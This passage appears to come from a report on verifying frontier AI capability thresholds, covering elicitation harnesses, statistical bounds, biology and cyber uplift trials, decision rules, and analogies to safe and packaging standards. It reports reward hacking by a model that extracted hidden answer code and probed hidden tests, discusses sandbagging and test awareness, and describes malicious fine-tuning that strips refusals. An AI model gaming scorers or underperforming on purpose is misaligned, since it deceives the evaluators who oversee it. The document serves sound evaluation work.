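The figure a verifier should use depends on the threat model. An attacker who can immediately see whether an exploit works can make four attempts and keep the one that succeeds, but a novice who gets four different answers about a failed cell culture and can't tell which is right gains much less.

### Three claims and the setup each one needs

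OpenAI's playbook, published on May 29, 2026, divides the claims an evaluation can support into three kinds. The table gives the test setup OpenAI recommends for each.

| Claim | Setup | What the report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Strong elicitation: the system can do tasks of a certain type | The best harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use | The setup, its cost, and why it is a fair stand-in for such a user |
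| Controlled comparison: one system outperforms another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with one shared harness or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared setup and its known limitations |
| Safeguard robustness: the protections withstand a certain attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question | The protections tested, the attack strategy and the effort allowed |

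A fixed harness is right for comparing models because it keeps the test the same. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and curve-fitting for every model, with a small set of reusable harnesses. When it enlarged its task suite and moved to new test software in January 2026, it retested models in the new setup so that a change in the test wouldn't look like progress.

Using the same harness for every model can be wrong when the goal is to show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 performed better on its cyber ranges when the harness used compaction, which preserves the important parts of a long session as it grows. A shared harness without compaction would test every model under the same conditions, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do. A criminal has no reason to use the weaker harness, so a verifier has to test the model with the strongest one a criminal could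 plausibly build. If the developer instead claims that the model has reached the threshold, success in any harness is enough to show it.

Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 likewise serve different purposes. Critics in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* objected that the 99.9 percent score came from a harness that rival developers can't use. Their objection is a good reason to use the 62.7 percent score when ranking Astra against other companies' models, but it doesn't show that Astra is incapable of the higher score.

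OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can still be dangerous. If a model completes an attack in 5 percent of its attempts and each attempt costs $200, an attacker would on average need 20 attempts and spend $4,000, which many criminal groups could afford.

### Guidance from a company under examination

OpenAI wrote this guidance for the people who check its models, so it has an interest in how they do it. Its advice on capability mostly goes against that interest, because stronger elicitation produces higher scores, which make it harder for OpenAI to claim that a model is below a threshold. The playbook calls avoidable underperformance caused by the harness or budget "a measurement failure".

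Other parts of the playbook suit OpenAI better. The company warns that a test of safeguards can exaggerate a danger if the testers' budget is too large. That is reasonable when the attacker in the threat model has little money, but it also gives a developer grounds to dismiss a successful attack as unrealistically expensive. OpenAI wants evaluators to test its models at least once through Codex, its own coding tool, and gives instructions for getting the best performance. A verifier who relied on these alone would depend on OpenAI to know, and disclose, the best way to run its model. It's safer to treat Codex as a minimum, as OpenAI itself suggests, and try other harnesses too.

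METR's practice and the UK institute's research support the core of the advice. METR adjusts its setup to each model before scoring it and checks whether the token budget was sufficient. The institute found that standard benchmarks with fixed budgets underestimate what models can do. But METR and the playbook both say that the setup can affect whether a model solves a task or finds a way around it. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task can change how often a model cheats. So a harness that produces more successes might also produce more that shouldn't count because the model cheated.

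### Runs that game the scorer

Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets credit through a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a model asked to speed up a program might alter the clock that times it. The verifier can find such runs by searching the logs for suspicious actions and having people read the flagged runs. METR says in its *February 2026 progress report* that it has improved the automated monitors it uses for this.

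The corrections can be large. OpenAI's playbook reports that METR initially estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers identified the successful runs in which the model had gamed the scoring.

METR couldn't settle on a single time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calculated in three ways. In June, METR (2026) reported that it had detected cheating by the model more often than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests.

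| Treatment of cheating runs | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

To see how one set of runs can produce such different results, suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks, of which three succeed honestly, three fail honestly and four involve cheating. Its success rate is 30 percent if testers count the cheating runs as failures, 50 percent if they discard them and 70 percent if they count them as successes. Discarding the cheating runs also leaves less data. For Sol, it left METR with none on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

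Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest value would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. No way of counting the cheating runs is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability, but counting it as a success credits it with work it didn't do. If the threshold concerns cyberattack, the cheating may be relevant evidence, since extracting hidden code from a test environment takes some of the same skills as an attack.

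METR considered none of the three values robust. It still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, relying on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but METR's own test contributed little to it. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

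### Refusals, contamination, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance

Refusals lower a model's score but aren't evidence of what it can do, so the verifier should report how many there were. If a model solves 40 of 100 tasks and refuses 30, it has solved 40 percent of the full set but 57 percent of the tasks it attempted. Neither figure is reliable, because models are likely to refuse the most dangerous tasks, which are often the ones that matter to the threshold. It is better to run the refused tasks on a helpful-only version of the model.

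Contamination raises a model's score. It can happen in training, or during the test if the model has internet access and finds the answers. A verifier can write new tasks, keep them private, and check whether a model can recite details of a task before attempting it. To protect its private tasks, METR tests open-source models only through hosting companies that retain no data. If the model can browse the web, the verifier also has to search the logs for pages that contained the answer.

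A developer can raise a model's score by training it on tasks similar to those in the test, even if the model never sees the test itself. *How to game the METR plot* points out that many of METR's longer tasks are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies already train their models to do. The resulting skill is real, but it may not extend to other tasks of the same length.

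Tasks can also be broken. A missing file, an ambiguous instruction or a wrong answer key can make a capable model fail, and a copy of the solution left in the test environment can let a weak model pass. The simplest check is to have a person do the task under the same conditions. METR generally gives its human testers the same instructions and tools as the models, so a successful human attempt shows that the task can be done. The verifier can then read the model's failed runs to see whether the model made a mistake or the test was faulty.

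A model may also do badly on purpose if it expects a high score to have unwelcome consequences, so verifiers compare its results with and without such consequences and read its reasoning. OpenAI's playbook reports that GPT-5.5 still answered correctly when Apollo Research made it understand that high scores might block its release. However, its reasoning showed clear signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52 percent of those runs, compared with none of the control runs.

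### Running out of hard tasks

METR can place an upper limit on a model's time horizon only if the model fails at enough tasks. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Since May, METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For example, the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). With so few long tasks, one or two extra successes can raise the estimated horizon considerably.

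Increases in the horizon are also hard to compare. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for the models. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

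Witkin's *Against the METR graph* rejects the measure more broadly, arguing that the tasks are unrealistic and that the human times come from a very small and biased sample. METR acknowledges much of the first point. Its tasks are self-contained, software can score them, and they involve no cooperation with other people, unlike most jobs.

In November, METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. In one of the new tasks, models designed tests of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. They found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human scoring makes it harder for a model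 to exploit a flaw in the scoring software, but verifiers then have to deal with disagreements between scorers.

Companies' records of their own work provide another comparison. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its coding agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The October rate ranged from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. GPT-5, released more than a year earlier, succeeded about half the time on METR's tasks of a little over two hours. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like OpenAI's that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice.

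Part of this gap may come from how the two organisations estimate human time. METR times people who are new to the task and thinks its figures are probably too high for experienced staff. OpenAI's estimates presumably assume researchers who know the company's code, and an insider might finish in two hours what takes a newcomer a day. Even so, METR's benchmark alone is weak evidence that a model has reached a threshold for automating AI research. A verifier would also want success rates on the developer's real projects and the developer's rules for counting a task as a success.

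## From test scores to a verdict

One valid success shows that a model has a capability, but failures only put an upper bound on its success rate. If a model takes over a test network once, without cheating or human help, it has the capability. If it fails ten times, it may be unable to do it, or it may succeed in one run out of eight, since a model with that success rate would fail ten times in a row about a quarter of the time. Claims that a model is below a threshold are therefore harder to verify than claims that it has reached one, because they usually rest on failures.

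### What a string of failures leaves open

Suppose a model succeeds with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails all n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a value of p as implausible if it would give the observed result less than 5 percent of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the highest success rate that n failures leave open, called the 95 percent upper bound:

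p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Runs, all of them failures | 95 percent upper bound on the success rate | Shortcut, 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39 percent | 50 percent |
| 10 | 26 percent | 30 percent |
| 30 | 9.5 percent | 10 percent |
| 60 | 4.9 percent | 5 percent |
| 300 | 1.0 percent | 1 percent |

METR gives a model six runs at each task, so six failures at one task are, on their own, weak evidence that the model can't do it. More runs are expensive. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per run on its cyber range, and at that limit sixty runs would use up to six billion tokens.

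Low success rates matter because an attacker may be able to try more often than the tester did. At a success rate of 5 percent, ten test runs will miss the capability 60 percent of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but someone who makes a hundred attempts has a more than 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.994). Whether an attacker gets a hundred attempts depends on the threat model. A criminal scanning poorly maintained servers can keep trying, but an intruder whose first mistake sets off an alarm can't.

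All of this assumes that the runs are independent and have the same chance of success. Runs are not independent if their failures share a cause. If the harness garbles every command, the verifier learns no more from three hundred failures than from one, and the 1 percent in the table is meaningless.

It also fails when targets differ. Suppose the model has no chance against half of all networks and a 10 percent chance per attempt against the rest, for an average of 5 percent. An attacker who makes a hundred attempts on one network picked at random will succeed only about half the time, because the model can't break into half the networks. But an attacker who tries a hundred different networks once each still has a 99 percent chance of breaking into at least one.

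Attempts can also build on each other. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that one AI model exploited the progress a different model had already made on the same target. This would inflate the results of later test runs, and in a real attack it would make later attempts more dangerous than earlier ones.

### Three completions in ten attempts

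In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole of "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

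With ten attempts, the underlying rates are very uncertain. The exact 95 percent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 percent for 3 completions and about 26 to 88 percent for 6. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37 percent of the time. So the range results alone don't establish that the newer checkpoint was better at this attack.

The number of completed attempts doesn't clearly separate Mythos Preview from Claude Opus 4.6, which completed none of its ten attempts but could still have a success rate of up to 26 percent. The average number of steps completed, 22 for Mythos Preview and 16 for Opus 4.6, is more informative because it measures how far each run got, not only whether it finished.

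One clean completion is enough to show that Mythos Preview *can* complete the simulated attack, so a verifier checking only that doesn't need these intervals. The verifier does need to know what the simulation left out. The network had no active defenders and lacked defensive tools that real companies often have. The simulation didn't penalize a model for actions that would have triggered a security alert. The model also started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to get.

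AISI therefore limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended systems that an attacker has already entered, and said it couldn't be sure how the model would do against well-defended ones. OpenAI's Critical threshold requires an attack on hardened targets, so the model wouldn't have met it even by completing this range in ten out of ten attempts.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on industrial control systems, and in April Mythos Preview failed to complete it. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office network, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. By May, the newer checkpoint had completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, so the April result did not hold for a later version of the same model.

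### A trial with 153 novices

Thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern what a person can do with a model's help, so the verifier has to allow for differences between people as well as between runs. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

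Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a gene for a fluorescent protein. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

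The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

So few people finished that the trial was unlikely to detect a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the completion rate they saw, they had about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 320 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent.

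The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The two intervals share an upper end by coincidence.) This estimate applies to single tasks, not to completing the whole workflow.

Suppose a developer defined "significant" help as at least doubling a novice's chance of success. The interval includes 2, so the trial doesn't rule out a doubling. It also includes 1, so the trial doesn't establish that AI helped at all. If the estimate's uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the published interval implies about a 13 percent probability that the true figure is 2 or more. If the threshold were a tripling instead, the same data would be fairly good evidence that the mid-2025 models fell short.

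The AI group showed signs of a benefit. It had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and 69 percent of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of the other group. But many participants didn't make full use of the models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

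### What later studies add

Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave plausible but wrong answers. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks to see how much this mattered. They looked at the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right fragments from a list before starting laboratory work.

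Only 29 people in the AI group began their last attempt with fragments and a method that could have worked. The original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, but many of them had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones. Twelve people completed the task, which is 41 percent of the 29 and about twice the rate that the original count implied, so poor lab technique was less of a problem than it had seemed. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants. The trial's result therefore partly reflects errors that newer models don't make, and a repeat with those models could well find more uplift.

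In cybersecurity, a similar null result was out of date within a year. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had found that chatbots from August 2025 gave people no statistically significant uplift on a set of hacking challenges, and almost nobody solved the harder ones. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic's April 2026 models with little human guidance. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. RAND's trial had measured how well people worked with a chatbot, but by 2026 an attacker could leave most of the work to the model.

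No later laboratory trial of comparable size seems to have appeared by December 2026. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes an earlier, much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory that had employees with no laboratory experience put new DNA into bacteria. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still relied on the Hong trial and called the evidence on laboratory uplift mixed. It contrasted this evidence with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

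The AI company Reflection says it is in the early stages of its own laboratory trials. Meanwhile, it ran a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either its Beam model or a competitor's, Kimi K3. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concedes that the study is not statistically significant, but concludes from the small sample and an outlier that neither model gives novices material help. That doesn't follow, because a small sample with an outlier makes the result inconclusive. The trial would support Reflection's conclusion only if the plans were too poor to be plausibly explained by bad luck.

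### Decision rules

A verifier needs a rule for turning such results into a verdict, and should choose it before seeing the data. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, gives a fully specified example. In the study, 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, with or without an unreleased model, and specialists scored the plans without knowing which ones had been made with the model.

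Their core rule counts uplift as material only if at least one score rises by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale. Both conditions must hold for people who planned with the model from the start and for people who used it to improve an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met the rule. Amazon changed the model's training and filters, and the model no longer exceeded the limit in a repeat of the test.

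This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever suspects danger. A small or noisy study seldom produces a significant result, so it will usually clear the model. A model can also raise the risk severalfold without reaching the minimum increase. If specialists judged that it raised an attack's chance of causing mass casualties from 2 to 11 percent, the increase would be more than fivefold but would fall short of the required ten percentage points.

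The opposite rule declares a model below the threshold only if the upper end of the interval is below the threshold. If the invented twofold criterion were applied to the Hong trial, a significance rule would clear the models, but the upper-bound rule would not, because the upper bound of 2.62 is more than 2. Under the upper-bound rule, a developer that wants a favourable verdict has to pay for a larger study, which seems the better incentive when the claim is that a model is safe.

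The verifier can add a safety margin for what the test may have missed, much as UL's testers apply more voltage to a charger's insulation than it will meet in use. Suppose the threshold is a 20 percent success rate on a certain attack. Fourteen straight failures bring the upper bound to 19 percent, just under the threshold. If the verifier thinks a better harness or a larger budget could double the success rate, it should require a bound below 10 percent, which takes 29 straight failures. The verifier has to use judgment to set the margin, but readers can see it and dispute it.

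#### Easier tests

A verifier learns more from a model's failure on a test that any dangerous model would almost certainly pass. Suppose the verifier initially sees a 30 percent chance that a model has a certain capability. If a capable model would pass a hard test 20 percent of the time and an incapable one never would, failure lowers the estimate to about 26 percent. If a capable model would pass an easier test 98 percent of the time and an incapable one 40 percent of the time, failure lowers it to about 1 percent.

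The easier test has to cover something the attack requires. Choosing a task that people find easy is not enough because, as AISI points out, AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes others that people find hard.

Developers are running out of such tests. In a post for METR (2026), a researcher on the Hong trial writes that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks. In cybersecurity, AISI found that Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of expert-level challenges, whereas no model had solved any at that level before April 2025.

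#### Expert judgement

When test results are inconclusive, a verifier can ask specialists. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had a panel of biologists work through scenarios of their own with a helpful-only model and rate how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. Specialists can notice when a model skips an essential step, which an automatic score may miss.

Experts are less reliable at predicting what novices will do. Before the results of the Hong trial were known, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted in a survey that 12 percent of participants would finish the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. The real figures were 6.6 and 5.2 percent. A verifier that relies on a panel should therefore publish the individual ratings and the reasons for them, so readers can see whether the experts agreed.

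#### "Cannot rule out"

The remaining option is to say that the tests can't rule the capability out. Developers then often treat the threshold as reached, as OpenAI did with Astra. When a verifier reaches this conclusion, it is useful only with an explanation. The model may have completed most but not all of the attack, the test may have been too small, or nobody may have run a suitable test. In the first case, the next model will probably cross the threshold. The other two cases call for more testing.

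### False alarms and misses

The choice of rule depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let q be the probability that the model has the capability, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Treating the threshold as reached is the cheaper choice on average when q × M is greater than (1 − q) × F, or

q > F / (F + M)

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should apply the protections once q exceeds 17 percent. If it is ten times as bad, the cut-off falls to 9 percent. The 13 percent chance of a doubling in the Hong trial lies between these cut-offs, so people who agree about the data could still disagree about what to do.

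A false alarm costs money and leads the model to turn away scientists with legitimate questions. The harm from a miss is much harder to estimate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. That is an opinion about an event with few precedents, but it suggests that a large uplift in the laboratory wouldn't produce an equal increase in attacks.

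If M is a pandemic, almost any q justifies protections, so a developer could skip the testing and protect everything. This objection is serious, but it is weaker if protections come in degrees and the developer can change them later. The post for METR argues that a few months at a somewhat higher risk may be tolerable for a model on the developer's own servers, if misuse is unlikely, because the developer can tighten the safeguards when a trial finds a problem. A developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, so missing a dangerous capability is worse for a model released that way, and the verdict should require stronger evidence.

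Waiting for a perfect trial isn't practical either. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks still predict anything, and building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Starting on safeguards early also makes a false alarm less harmful, because the developer has had time to reduce mistaken refusals.

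Verifiers have no special authority to decide how many scientists a model should refuse to help in order to prevent one attack. Governments and developers should set that ratio, or at least the burden of proof, before the test. If the verifier publishes its counts and intervals along with the verdict, a reader who weighs refusals and attacks differently can work out a different verdict.

### How to word the verdict

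A verdict shouldn't claim more than the tests support. The table gives wordings for three results, the second of them hypothetical.

| Result | What a verifier can say | What it can't say |
|---|---|---|
| 3 completions in 10 runs on AISI's range | The model can take over a small, undefended network on its own once it has access | The model can attack hardened targets |
| No completions in 10 runs | In this setup, the success rate is probably below 26 percent | The model can't carry out the attack |
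| The Hong trial | For novices using models from mid-2025, help with a typical task was probably between 0.74 and 2.62 times | AI doesn't help novices in the laboratory |

OpenAI recommends that a report state the claim under test, the exact system, the number of attempts and the checks for invalid runs. If results were still improving when the budget ran out, the report should call them a lower bound. A verifier should add the decision rule, the edition of the framework and the assurance level. For an invented Model M, a complete verdict might then read:

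> We tested the helpful-only version of Model M, as it stood on 12 November, in 60 independent runs of the network attack described in the annex, with up to 100 million tokens per run. It never completed the attack. In this setup, its success rate is below 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, and no run made further progress in its last 40 million tokens. We read all 60 logs and found no refusals or software faults. We did not test defended networks or attacks guided by a person. Before testing, we agreed to call the model below the threshold if the upper bound on its success rate was under 10 percent. By that rule, it is below the threshold for autonomous network attack in the May edition of the developer's framework. Our assurance level is AAL-1.

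If the model had completed one of the 60 runs, the upper bound would be about 7.7 percent. The model would still be below the threshold under the rule, but the verifier could no longer say it had seen no sign of the capability, and the verdict should report the success in its first line. With two completions, the bound would be about 10.1 percent, just over the limit, and the verdict would have to be "not shown to be below". A framework that has only the verdicts "reached" and "not reached" does not cover this result, so developers should say in advance which protections apply when a verifier gives it.

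## Users and uses that nobody listed in advance

Manufacturers can't know in advance who will try to break into a safe or which children will find a bottle of pills. Two established standards deal with this by describing the kind of person a product must resist, and for how long. Developers of frontier models face the same problem on a larger scale, because anyone with an account can use a model for something its developer never considered.

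### Rating a safe without knowing the burglar

ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2011), known as UL 687, sorts combination-locked safes into classes by the attack they withstand. TL stands for tools, TRTL for torches and tools, and TXTL for torches, explosives and tools. The number is how many minutes the safe must withstand the attack, and X6 means the testers attack the body as well as the door. The table shows four of the ten classes.

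| Class | What the testers may use | Minutes | Where they attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL-15 | Hand tools, lock picks, electric tools, carbide drills, pressure devices | 15 | Door and front face |
| TL-30X6 | The same, plus cutting wheels and power saws | 30 | All six sides |
| TRTL-60X6 | The same, plus a cutting torch | 60 | All six sides |
| TXTL-60X6 | The same, plus high explosive | 60 | All six sides |

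The clock runs only while a tester is working on the safe, so a 30-minute test can take hours. According to the retailer Safe and Vault Store, UL's engineers get the blueprints of a TL-30X6 safe in advance and look for weak points. They succeed if they open the door or cut a hole of six square inches. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Underwriters Labs* describes one of these engineers, Frank Mullozzi, as an expert safecracker.

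Gun safes are tested under another standard, which also limits the number of attackers. UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification* describes the lowest level as an attack by one technician using common hand tools for five minutes, and the next as an attack by two technicians using carbide drills and pressure devices for ten minutes.

UL can rate a safe without knowing who will try to break into it. A TL-30X6 rating covers 30 minutes of attack with tools such as saws and drills, but not torches, so it would still be correct if a burglar got in with those tools after 45 minutes or with a torch after 20. A jeweller whose alarm brings a guard within 15 minutes can work out which class to buy.

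### Testing a medicine bottle on children

US rules for child-resistant packaging specify the age of the children it must keep out and require testing with real children of that age. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the tester starts with 50 children aged 42 to 51 months. No more than a fifth of them may come from one site, so a single nursery with unusually dexterous children can't decide the result.

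The children sit in pairs in a familiar place, and the tester gives each child a package and asks them to open it. They may bang it, pry at it, talk to each other and watch each other try. After five minutes, the tester silently opens another package in front of any pair that hasn't finished, tells them they may use their teeth, and gives them five more minutes.

A package passes at this stage if no more than 3 of the 50 children open it in the first five minutes and no more than 5 in the full ten. It fails if at least 11 open it in the first five minutes or at least 15 in the full ten. For results in between, the tester adds groups of 50 children until the package passes or fails. With 200 children, the limits are 30 openings (15 percent) in the first five minutes and 40 (20 percent) in the full ten.

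The early pass marks work much like the upper-bound rule for AI models. If three of 50 children open a package, the 95 percent upper bound on the true rate is just under 15 percent, and if five do, it is just under 20 percent. A package can therefore pass early only with a convincing result. The final stage has no such margin. A package that 30 of 200 children open in the first period is within the limit, even though the true rate could be almost 20 percent.

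The rules also require testing on 100 adults aged 50 to 70, because a bottle that nobody could open would pass the child test. At least 90 of them must open the package within five minutes, then open an identical one and close it properly within a minute.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission acknowledged in the Federal Register (1994) that the original tests for child-resistant packaging predated its wide use and so were not based on "actual use experience". It revised them in the Federal Register (1995), 22 years after the first version. The consent form for adult testers says that such packages on prescription medicines alone may have saved more than 350 children since 1974, so the original tests were apparently good enough to start with, though deployment data later improved them.

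The panel is an imperfect stand-in for the children the law protects. The law covers children under five, but the oldest on the panel are about four and a quarter, and an older child may well do better.

### Classes of user for a model

A verifier can apply the same method to a model by replacing the list of users with a class of users who have a stated level of skill, tools and time. The verifier then tests the most capable people the class allows and limits the verdict to that class. Threat models usually distinguish four classes, but no standard fixes the boundaries, and the descriptions below are illustrative.

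| Class | Skill | Tools and money | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | No training in the field | An ordinary computer and a subscription | Weeks |
| Trained individual | A relevant degree or work experience | Some professional equipment, personal savings | Months |
| Well-resourced group | Specialists in several fields | Its own laboratory or servers, millions of dollars | A year or more |
| State | Whole institutes | Almost no limit, including the means to steal a model | Years |

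The same model can reach a capability threshold for one class of user but not for another. Suppose verifiers test novices, trained individuals and well-resourced groups on a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. With the model's help, the success rate rises from 1 to 10 percent for novices, from 30 to 45 percent for trained individuals, and from 80 to 82 percent for well-resourced groups. If the threshold is a doubling of the success rate, the model reaches it only for novices. If the threshold is a rise of ten percentage points, the model reaches it only for trained individuals. The model reaches neither threshold for well-resourced groups.

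A trial with undergraduates, such as the one by Hong and colleagues, gives a verifier little evidence about Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, because that threshold concerns expert teams. Likewise, a model that doesn't impress specialists may still help a beginner.

Skill is becoming less useful for defining classes of users in cybersecurity. When Sperisen and colleagues let an AI agent work through hacking challenges with little human guidance, the person supplied hardly any skill. A verifier testing for that kind of attack should probably define the novice by budget and access and let the agent carry out the attack, so that the result doesn't depend on how well beginners write instructions.

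### Capability instead of intended purpose

Much product law starts from what the manufacturer says a product is for. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applications, must consider the risks of using the system for its intended purpose, as described in the provider's instructions and advertising. The provider must also consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside that purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour.

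American packaging rules, for example, require child-resistant packaging for liquid household products with more than 5 percent methacrylic acid. They exempt a pen-like applicator if an absorbent material holds the acid and the acid will come out only through the tip "under any reasonably foreseeable conditions of use". An engineer can list those conditions for a pen, much as for a phone charger.

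A general-purpose model is intended for nearly any use, and its foreseeable misuses are just as broad. A developer's terms can forbid weapons work, but they don't stop a user who ignores them. If a developer could limit a verifier to testing intended uses, it could avoid an unwelcome verdict by rewriting its terms.

Capability thresholds apply regardless of a model's intended purpose. If the hypothetical Model M can write working exploits for hardened browsers, it has that capability whether its developer sells it as a coding assistant or a homework tutor. The AI Act also changes its approach for general-purpose models. It identifies those with systemic risk mainly by their capabilities, using the computing power spent on training as a first indicator.

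Rules written for one use can also turn out too narrow. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope seems to have been too limited to change employers' behaviour much.

A capability test ignores purpose, so it can't distinguish an attacker from the security researchers for whom OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber. It also doesn't measure how many people would want to do harm with the model. Its result can therefore establish that protections are necessary, but a developer needs other evidence to decide who should have access.

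### Users who change the model

A safe's rating depends on the safe staying where its owner put it, because a burglar who could carry it away would have more time to open it and could use any tools he liked. A TL-30X6 safe has to weigh at least 750 pounds or come with instructions for anchoring it. Intertek, another testing company, lists a similar requirement for the second level of gun safe.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune away its refusals or train it in a dangerous skill, and the developer can't see them doing it or revoke their access. The verifier's verdict therefore has to cover every version that a determined user could make from the model.

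Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous the worst of these versions could be. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call their method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating biological threats, gave the model a web browser, and trained it on the tasks by reinforcement learning. For cybersecurity, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, contests in which players break into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

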